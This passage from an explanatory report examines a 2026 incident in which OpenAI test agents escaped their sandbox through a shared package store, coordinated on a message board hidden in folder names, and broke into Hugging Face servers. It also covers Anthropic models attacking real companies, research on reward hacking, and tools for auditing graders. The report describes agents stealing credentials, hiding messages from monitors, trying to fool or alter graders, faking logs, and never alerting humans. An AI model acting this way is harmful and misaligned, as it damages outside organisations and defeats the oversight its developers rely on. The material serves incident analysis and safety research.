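The earliest known file that an agent wrote to the store dates from 20 April 2026. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it couldn't open without internet access. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried to make the store fetch the documents, which failed but left a file in the store. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, and left a note in the store asking for it.

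On 13 May, other agents began to find such notes and add their own, and the store became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. A month later, agents gained administrator rights over the store through another flaw. These agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software and retrieve a flag. The agents used the store so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July.

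OpenAI took the store offline and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. It removed the shared login details from new runs, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights and limited the requests they could make. The rebuild also erased the messages. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt store came online, agents reached the internet through it again, this time using a zero-day. They also set up a new message board.

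The sandbox had other boundaries besides the store. On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machines around their containers. One of them then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls stopped it. It got out instead through the store, a route the controls did not cover.

On 10 July, an agent found login details for 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and shared them on the board. The next day, agents combined stolen access with unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to read secrets from its servers and then run their own commands there. Less than 13 hours after running code on a single server process, they had administrator access to several groups of servers. In total, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers and copied four private code repositories.

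Hugging Face's own records match these dates. According to the company's timeline, which Dubach summarises in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered its production systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July. The Decoder reported that the company counted about 17,600 automated actions. The agents broke in on a Saturday, and the repairs listed in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) include an alarm that reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

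Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity by the store's accounts led OpenAI to investigate its agents. Responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, and in that time agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. On 20 July, OpenAI found stolen login details among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised some that it had already replaced. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

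### The warnings OpenAI missed

People at OpenAI had noticed parts of this three times before the attack.

| Date | What they noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Nobody recognised the wider implications |
| 27 June | Responders to a security alert found that ExploitGym agents were using the store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
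| 5 July | After the outage, responders found that someone had taken over the store as an administrator | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed testing two days later |

The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how important the message board was, although other staff had seen it in May and June. They dealt with the flaw and the exposed login details, as they might have after an ordinary break-in, but the agents could still communicate through the rebuilt store. In its summary, OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

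OpenAI was also using programs that monitor models' written reasoning and flag worrying passages, but did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That claim may be slightly optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour.

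### Messages in folder names

The early notes were ordinary files. The agents' login details for downloading packages also let them store files, so they could create the first message board without exploiting a software flaw. The board resembled one of Lampson's storage channels.

After the rebuild, agents could still create folders in the store's cache, and they put their messages in the folder names. This was a covert channel only in the sense that folder names were never meant for communication. Anyone who listed the folders could read the messages.

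Such a channel can carry a lot of data. If a name has 200 characters and each is one of 64 possible symbols, it holds

200 × log₂ 64 = 1,200 bits.

That is enough for four 256-bit secret keys. The noisy timing channel in the discussion of Lampson's problem needed about 15 minutes to send one key. Agents could also send whole files by splitting them across many names.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed account of the board in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They identified 5,855 files spread over more than a million folder names, or about 180 names per file. About 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

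The store had an observation leak even before the first message. An isolated agent should see the same thing regardless of what agents in other sandboxes do, but the store's cache showed which packages others had fetched. Some agents worked out from this that other agents existed.

Patching a zero-day does not fix either problem. Removing agents' permission to create folders would stop them writing messages there, but they could still see one another's downloads in a shared cache. Giving each sandbox its own fixed, read-only collection of packages should prevent both. Its agents could then install only the packages in that collection, which brings back the difficulty of predicting what they will need.

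### What the agents were after

In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been trying to obtain solutions to ExploitGym, but later evidence suggests that most already had what they needed to score. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, and they believed the grader would check the record of their actions to see whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. Many therefore wanted to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

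Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals. The model classified 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, so most were interested in both. It classified the grader as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives are hard to separate because a record of an earlier attempt might also show how the grader had judged it.

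OpenAI's version of the grader never ran the check that the agents expected, so they could have submitted the calculated flags on the first day and received full marks. According to OpenAI, the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

Agents used the board to do some work that none could have done alone. A run ends when the agent submits its answer, so an agent normally can't observe the grader. Several agents left programs behind to report on the grader after their runs ended. The reports came too late to help the agents that left the programs, but other agents could read them on the board. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

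About 700 agents took part in the attack. Many recognised that it was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some refused to join, and one agent vetoed another's plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. Such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

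The review has important limits. OpenAI chose its dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential information, although the reviewers say that every important removal was mentioned. They could not read all the records, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They did not catch it lying but were not confident that they would have noticed. The records were also not entirely reliable, because agents had faked the result of a command in about 7% of them, though every case the reviewers found was a small and obvious test.

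### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, shut down the research model behind most of the attack and removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes. Untrusted code now has to run inside virtual machines. Independent network controls apply to each sandbox and to the surrounding cluster, so breaking into one service should no longer be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still use.

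JFrog has also fixed flaws in Artifactory. Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the release notes for one new version credit OpenAI with finding eight of them. The fixes help other companies that use the product, but other undiscovered flaws may remain. OpenAI's new design starts from the assumption that any single service or machine may fail.

OpenAI is also setting clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the responders of 27 June would probably have stopped the test if the alert had counted as serious enough. OpenAI paused some training as well, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that the company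 was delaying its Astra model.

### Anthropic's open connections

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, a model broke into a real organisation's systems.

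These models could get online without defeating a barrier. The evaluation company Irregular had built the environments, and a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic left the internet connection open, although according to the instructions there was no connection. This was a sandbox misconfiguration, whereas OpenAI's agents got past a restriction that was in force.

Each model had to find a flag on a machine belonging to a fictional company.

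- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one, and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it.
- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

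Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The total may include many runs that had no working connection, so this rate doesn't measure how often a model attacks real systems when it can reach them.

The count was also too low. Anthropic later found runs that its first search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. That brought the total to four incidents in seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In all four incidents, the agent acted alone and did not try to hide what it had done.

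### Bad environments or dangerous models

One interpretation of these events is that the developers built their test environments badly. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* takes this view of Anthropic's incidents and points out that one contractor built all four tests. The models had false information about where they were, and their instructions did not limit where they could look for the flag. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. A similar argument applies to OpenAI, which gave isolated agents a shared store, set them some tasks that may have had no solution, and left its monitors off. Both companies had also switched off safeguards that their public products have, so they could measure what the models could do.

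The other interpretation is that the models are dangerous and the environments only gave them an opportunity. OpenAI's agents had instructions to use one specified vulnerability, and many acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. Similar behaviour also occurs outside hacking tests. OpenAI reports that a model got round its sandbox's restrictions during a test of machine-learning research to publish a result on a public website. In November 2026, OpenAI also reported that a research model had got round a failed web proxy. Some open connections are deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute had chosen to give Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test in which the model took unauthorised actions online.

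Anthropic has moved towards the second interpretation. In July, it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, reasoning that the models believed they were in a simulation. Its later study attributes them partly to reckless behaviour and biased reasoning about the evidence. The researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record after changing what it could see. Stronger signs that the internet was real made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that stopped without intervention may have done so by chance, since it continued the attack in most of its reruns.

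The two interpretations are compatible, since an escape needs both an opening and a model that tries to use it. Removing either would have prevented the harm. A better way to weigh the two factors is to change one while keeping the other the same.

How often models attack infrastructure depends heavily on their instructions and environment. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from its public products could reduce models' attempts to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue its attack when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

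The risk also depends on the model. In a simulated test based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting what they would do on the real internet.

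Bad construction explains more of the Opus 4.7 incident than of the OpenAI one. Opus 4.7 had an open connection, and a real company had the right name. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, and ordinary checks of the network settings would not have revealed a zero-day in the store. Better handling of the warnings might have stopped the agents in May or June, but they would still have been looking for a way out.

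## What leads an AI system to look for leaks

Layzell's evolutionary search changed circuit connections at random and kept whatever scored well. It produced circuits that picked up radio signals, although nothing in the search represented a radio. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 instead read about their own test, formed beliefs about how the grader worked and planned how to fool it.

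Blind and deliberate search can both lead to a reward hack, but only an agent that reasons can aim for a leak many steps away when none of the steps earns any reward by itself.

### Stumbling on a leak and looking for one

Without special prompting, training versions of several leading models reason about what the grader (the program that scores them) rewards. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The definition applies whether the model values a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else.

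Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models ordinary computing tasks that could be solved honestly or by a shortcut. One task was to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 looked through the folder, found an index meant for the grader and copied the answers in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was supposed to train and evaluate a small model, read the program that checks submissions, saw that it tested only whether certain files and numbers were present, and made up plausible numbers.

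R1-Zero's written reasoning described this as a sensible way to save time. Where models showed their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, often of this kind. The other 28% are harder to classify because, without a stated reason, it is unclear whether the model looked for the shortcut or came across it. A stated reason is not conclusive either, since written reasoning can leave out what influenced the model.

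An AI system can look for leaks without intending to break rules. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and some may have misunderstood what the rules allowed. OpenAI's July agents are a clearer case of intent. According to OpenAI, they sometimes tried to erase or alter their records to hide from the grader how they had obtained a flag, and their reasoning was explicit about the deception. None of the observed attempts changed the logs that the graders and monitors used, and there was little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers.

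### How a reward strengthens a leak

Reinforcement learning makes the actions in higher-scoring attempts more likely. If the score arrives only at the end, this generally applies to every action in the attempt. An agent that explored its sandbox, found a leak and used it to score higher becomes more likely to use that leak and also more likely to explore.

Suppose a system has two strategies. The honest one succeeds in 20% of attempts and so earns an average reward H = 0.2. The leak works every time and earns L = 1. At first, the system uses the leak in only one attempt in 1,000. As a simplified training rule, let each round multiply the weight of a strategy by 2 raised to the power of its average reward. After n rounds, the ratio of leaky attempts to honest ones is

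(1/999) × 2^(n(L − H)).

| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the leak |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 15 | 80% |
| 20 | 98.5% |

The average score rises from about 0.2 to nearly 1. Someone watching only the score would think training was going very well, even though the system was no better at the task.

The rule is too generous in one respect, because training cannot reward a strategy that the system hasn't tried. With 16 attempts per round, a strategy that the system uses once in 1,000 attempts turns up in only about one round in 63. A system that searches blindly may therefore go a long time without finding the leak, then change quickly once it does. An agent that can read its surroundings and tries the leak in one attempt out of ten has a better than 80% chance of finding it in the first round.

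The leak-exploiting strategy also catches up sooner when the task is harder to do honestly. The two strategies become equally common after about 10/(L − H) rounds, which is 100 rounds if the honest strategy succeeds 90% of the time and 10 if it never succeeds.

Imperfect monitoring may not reverse this. If a monitor catches a share c of the leaky attempts and gives them zero reward, leaky attempts still average a reward of 1 − c. In the example, the monitor would have to catch more than 80% of them before honest attempts had the higher average. On an impossible task, where honest attempts get no reward, it would have to catch every leaky attempt or give the caught ones a negative reward to remove the leak's advantage.

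### Shortcuts in OpenAI's training runs

After the July incident, OpenAI searched the records of its training runs and found agents earning rewards in this way. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, though it could send test inputs to a hidden copy and compare the results. It used a flaw in the setup to obtain the hidden copy itself, submitted it as its own work, and received a positive reward.

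Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a local imitation of a social media site, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment widely, discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, and used this to change the time. Training rewarded this too, though it was less obviously cheating, because the post did show the right time. OpenAI acknowledges that people often want agents to find hidden shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide what training should punish. Most of the cheating OpenAI found was more ordinary, such as getting answers from public websites or a project's version history.

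Agents probed infrastructure outside their task more and more often during part of a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the July attack. This was especially common when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but says it can't guarantee that every task in such large runs has an intended solution. Each faulty task gives agents a chance to earn a reward by going around the obstacle.

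Training may also have encouraged the message board. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes this habit spread to situations where the tool was switched off. In rare cases, agents left notes in shared infrastructure as a memory aid or to test a system, and others found the notes and inferred that other agents were present. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during the run that OpenAI examined, but more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

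These findings fit the reinforcement explanation well, but they come from OpenAI's review of its own records. The outside investigators did not check them; Redwood Research notes that the earlier training incidents were out of scope. A stronger test would be to repeat the run without rewarding the shortcuts and see whether probing still increased.

### Unsolved tasks and long attempts

ExploitGym, the test the July agents were taking, contains 898 tasks. Its creators had warned that some might be impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

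OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on unsolved tasks, and over time they often turned to methods outside the rules. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to do more reasoning were more likely to probe the sandbox and join the board. Some were allowed far more reasoning than its public products offer.

These two causes are difficult to separate. Unsolved tasks probably also produced the longest attempts, so some of the 93% may reflect the extra time agents had to find the board. Either way, a developer that gives an agent an impossible task and a huge budget makes the agent more likely to look for leaks.

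Thaman's benchmark tests the effect of difficulty in a more controlled way. Each task had a harder version with more data, misleading files and tighter limits, but the same possible exploits. The typical honest solution took 23 tool calls in the harder version, up from 12.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
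| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose in all 13 models. Some of the small increases could be due to chance, but if increases and decreases were equally likely, all 13 would rise only about once in 8,000 times. The models were not learning during the test, so they must already have had a tendency to take shortcuts when honest work becomes laborious.

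Exploits also became more common in longer chains of tasks, with a sharp rise at five steps. Thaman points out that the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see. Before that step, an agent can confirm that its honest work is correct.

When stricter checks and less access to files made exploits harder, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models still completed nearly as many tasks (82.8%, compared with 83.2% before).

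### Seeing another agent cheat

OpenAI lists messages from other agents as a third cause, alongside impossible tasks and persistence. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this kind of influence in 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams with a shared record of submissions, and some submissions passed the automatic check by cheating.

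When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, so believing that the rules permit a cheat may not fully explain why agents copy it.

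The effect carried over to a different problem with an empty record. Among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

OpenAI's message board may therefore have encouraged agents to go outside their tasks, as well as spreading information about the sandbox, because each message was an example of an agent doing so. Vaid's agents were cheating on a check rather than breaking into anything, so the percentages don't apply directly to the July attack. But they suggest that blocking one agent's exploit is not enough if other agents can still read about it.

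### Does reinforcement learning cause reward hacking?

Thaman's benchmark includes two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly by imitating examples, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 exploited a shortcut in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).

The sample sizes imply about 275 scored cases per model, so the difference is roughly two exploits against 38, which is far too large to be chance. But 275 cases are too few to support the paper's separate rates for each type of task, such as 0.4% for V3 on data processing.

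The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because R1-Zero had more of it but lacked the examples of good answers that V3 had learned from. Either difference could explain the gap. OpenAI's models show a similar pattern, with a rate of 0.9% for GPT-4o and rates of 6.8% to 11.8% for the company's four reasoning models. But Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rates of zero on the standard tasks, and Thaman describes reinforcement learning as one part of how developers train such models. Reinforcement learning seems to raise the risk, but other training can apparently keep it low.

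Anthropic ran a more direct experiment in August 2026. Its researchers trained a large model on 80 real training environments that they knew to be hackable, then put it in simulations of recent incidents. The model learned to hack its rewards, and the effects went well beyond the original tasks:

- In a simulation based on a case at AISI, the instructions said that the internet was real and everything outside the test was off limits. The model attacked outside systems anyway, even after describing them as real.
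- In a simulation of the July incident, it attacked its package manager, stole login details, looked for the answer key on Hugging Face and tried to take over the grader.
- In another simulation, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face and stopped for ethical reasons. It checked that the target appeared real and attacked.

The version of the model from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack. The researchers tentatively conclude that reward hacking during training is a plausible contributor to the recent incidents. Their caution is justified, because the experiment used simulations and a before-and-after comparison can't by itself separate the effect of rewarded hacks from the effect of additional training. Still, it shows that a habit learned on ordinary training tasks can extend to serious attacks.

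The trained model appeared well aligned when there was no clear grader, or no misconduct that would earn a high reward. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain rewards beyond the current task. But it was dangerous when a score was at stake, and general tests of good behaviour gave little sign of this.

There is also evidence that rewarding a model for exploiting leaks does not always teach it to do so. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to train models to reward hack on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers put hints in the problem descriptions and tried many forms of reinforcement learning, mainly on two Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for exploits. In one run, the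 measure of hacking grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts to solve the problem, with mistakes that a weak test had missed.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's. The Qwen models were much smaller, and the researchers could study only the training runs they could afford. A model that rarely tries an exploit gives training little to reinforce, as in the example with two strategies. But the results are evidence against the idea that any model will quickly become a reward hacker once exploiting a leak increases its reward, and they suggest that models start with different tendencies.

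### How much instructions help

In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, attacks on infrastructure fell a hundredfold when the company replaced short, general instructions with those of its public products and also used those products' software. The instructions for Codex, its coding product, for example, include staying within bounds and avoiding harmful actions. OpenAI says only that the drop can be this large, so it may be smaller for other models or tasks.

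Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found a much smaller effect across 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without any instruction against cheating, 37.1% of successful attempts involved cheating. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but models solved only 26.1% of tasks honestly. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%.

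OpenAI looked only at attacks on infrastructure and changed the surrounding software as well as the prompt, whereas Kouremetis counted all cheating, including looking up solutions online. In four models, cheating became more common when a prompt forbade it. This may be partly noise, because each combination of model, task and prompt had only one run. More worryingly, the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing infrastructure. Forbidding the easiest shortcut may lead some agents to look for a leak instead.

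### Capability and propensity

EleutherAI's second experiment shows that a model can be capable of exploiting leaks but rarely do so unless asked. The researchers trained models on examples of 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both exploited about 35% of the problems. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, but Qwen exploited less than 5%.

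Testers who asked for exploits would have rated the two models as equally dangerous, while testers who assigned only ordinary tasks would have missed a skill that a different prompt could bring out in Qwen. Capability tests also work only if the model tries. GPT-5.2 scored low on SandboxEscapeBench partly because it refused or abandoned some runs.

More capable models do not necessarily cheat more often. In AISI tests reported in The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so they show no clear trend. CyberScoop reports that models' propensity to cheat was unrelated to their capability. AISI itself makes a weaker claim, quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried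 to cheat*, that cheating is substantially due to training techniques "and not just raw capability". Even if the rate stays constant, cheating could do more harm as models get better at it.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The seven models with the lowest rates are all from OpenAI or Anthropic.

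Gray Swan's idea of cheating includes not only finding a leak but also crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. The tracker measures this kind of carelessness and overreach as well as attempts to fool a grader.

OpenAI's place at the top of this ranking is compatible with what its agents did in July. The research model behind most of the attack was an unreleased prototype, and many of its runs combined an unsolved task with a large reasoning budget, few instructions and a message board full of examples. A rate measured on ordinary tasks may not hold under those conditions. Two Claude models with no exploits on Thaman's standard tasks, for example, produced some on the harder ones. To estimate how often agents will look for a way out of a particular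 sandbox, developers need to test them with the tasks, budgets and instructions they plan to use there.

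## How to test an environment for leaks

Some tests check a sandbox or grader for leaks, and others measure what agents do when they find one. A developer needs both, because a sealed sandbox may later develop a leak and a well-behaved model may later misbehave.

### Automated audits of graders

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark before anyone uses it. The agent first sets up the benchmark and maps every place where the grader handles something the tested model could influence. It then looks for eight kinds of flaw the researchers had identified in past incidents, such as answers the model can access or a grader that accepts test results from a container the model can alter. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official procedure. The exploit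 may use only information and actions that a model would have in a real test, since otherwise a high score would not be evidence of a flaw in the grader.

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. On nine of them, its exploits earned almost full marks without solving a single task. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can repair real software, restores its own test files before grading but not other files, so a nine-line settings file was enough to make every test report success. Most of the 219 flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. One flaw that affects every task can matter more than dozens that each affect one, so the total is a poor guide to how weak a benchmark is.

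The researchers then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. The patches stopped nearly all of the original exploits, but BenchJack soon found new ones. After that, only four benchmarks had less than half their original share of hackable tasks, on which an agent can score without doing the work. The researchers put these four through up to three rounds of attack and repair, which cut the share from nearly 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

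These were the four benchmarks where the first patch had worked, so the result is weak evidence about the other six. Some of those run the agent and the grader in the same process. Wang and colleagues call such flaws "design choices to be undone", which supports separating the grader from the agent from the start. The zeros also mean only that BenchJack found no further exploit, and another attacker might find one.

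The share of a benchmark's tasks that an audit finds hackable depends on how much the attacker knows and how long it searches. In a second audit, Zhong and colleagues gave three leading models 1,968 command-line tasks and told them to find shortcuts, without letting them read the graders' code. The models found exploits in 323 tasks, or 16%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, they found exploits in 13 of 89 tasks, whereas BenchJack, which could read the code, got nearly full marks on a version of Terminal-Bench that also had 89 tasks.

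### Hacker-fixer loops

Zhong and colleagues' main proposal is a loop of three AI agents. A hacker tries to pass the grader without doing the task, a fixer changes the grader to block the exploit, and a solver attempts the task honestly. If the solver fails, the loop discards the fixer's change. Otherwise the hacker attacks the new grader, for up to ten rounds.

Letting the hacker read the grader's code, which real agents usually can't do, widens the search, as does sharing patches between fixers working on different tasks. With this access to the code, one hacker raised its score on a GPU benchmark by slowing down the reference program, and the grader reported a 93,862-fold speed-up. A stronger model without access to the code didn't use this method in any of its 49 attempts.

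The researchers ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash, then tested the repaired graders against attacks from stronger models. Hinted attacks copied exploits that others had published.

| Attempts that passed | Before the loop | After the loop |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, hinted attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, unhinted attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, unhinted attacks by Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% |
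| Terminal-Bench, hinted attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench, unhinted attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% |

The zeros for KernelBench count only attacks that reported at least a 12-fold speed-up, so a more modest cheat would not appear in the table. The researchers also collected the attacks once and rescored the same programs against each version of the grader, so the attackers could not adapt to the new defences. The loop's own hacker, which could adapt, was still finding new exploits when the run ended after about 24 hours.

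The final KernelBench grader also rejected every honest solution. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver with a fixed reference program, which did not use the standard method of submitting a custom GPU kernel. The reference program therefore still passed when the fixer blocked that method along with the exploits. The researchers then showed the fixer some of the rejected honest solutions and had it relax the defences, which restored the pass rate to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Claude without letting any of the attacks back in.

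On Terminal-Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%, even though an AI solver checked each patch. In one task, the fixer added a test that compared a program's calculations with a reference. This stopped agents from faking a result, but it also rejected honest solutions that used a slightly different formula. A developer who reports only the fall in successful attacks would miss the honest solutions that the patches reject.

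Changing the grader can't fix some tasks. In one, the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. From inside the container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion. In the notation of the first section, two different low-level states have the same high-level state, and the grader can access only the high-level state. The task needs an environment in which the grader can examine the disk.

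### Comparing two implementations

Another way to find a leak is to score the same attempt twice, using two implementations that should agree. If the scores are S₁ and S₂, a developer investigates whenever

|S₁ − S₂| > d,

where d allows for harmless differences. This does not require the developer to know what the leak is.

In the simple case of the lander, replacing the 8-bit sensor with a 16-bit one would change the reading for only one of the 256 possible impacts. That impact is the hardest crash, which scores 255 with the first sensor and −1 with the second. Comparing the sensors on one randomly chosen landing would reveal the fault only once in 256 times, but comparing them on the best-scoring landing would reveal it immediately. The highest scores are the best ones to check because the optimiser has already searched for landings that score well.

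For a physics simulator, the second implementation can be the same program with a shorter time step. The simulated spring in the section on physics multiplied its energy by 2.7 in one second with a step of 0.01 seconds, and by 1.65 with half that step. A real spring's motion does not depend on anybody's step length, so the gap is a warning. It also gives an estimate of the true answer. The logarithms of the two growth factors are 0.995 and 0.499. If the error is proportional to the step, the logarithm for a step of zero is about

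2 × 0.499 − 0.995 ≈ 0.00,

which corresponds to no growth at all. Nearly all the extra energy therefore comes from the simulator. This works less neatly for a walking robot, where a tiny change in the first contact can alter every later step. Average scores over many runs are then more useful than single trajectories.

The same method applies to other layers. A 64-bit calculation can check a 16-bit one, an independent proof checker can check a formal proof, and a clock in a separate process can check a GPU's timer. In the earlier example of a GPU kernel that moved its work to a second queue, the internal timer showed a 20-fold speed-up, but an outside clock would have shown a slight slowdown.

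Comparing two implementations cannot reveal a fault they share. It can also fail when their faults differ, as when a false proof of the Collatz conjecture passed two proof checkers, each with its own flaw. Comparison also can't reveal a badly chosen score. Karl Sims's creatures that grew tall and fell over would have fallen in any accurate simulator, and a model that copies the reference program will pass whichever clock is used to time it. A disagreement doesn't always mean cheating, because legitimate programs round differently and outside clocks include delays unrelated to the program.

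The second score is also best kept out of training. If it becomes part of the reward, the optimiser will start to favour attempts that fool both implementations, and comparing the two scores will gradually stop revealing leaks.

### Siren

Audits and comparisons look for openings, but a test can also start with known openings and measure what models do about them. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes one such test, Siren, which Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before release. SandboxEscapeBench also planted weaknesses, but its prompts told models to escape. Siren gives models routine work, so it measures more directly whether they tend to escape without being told to.

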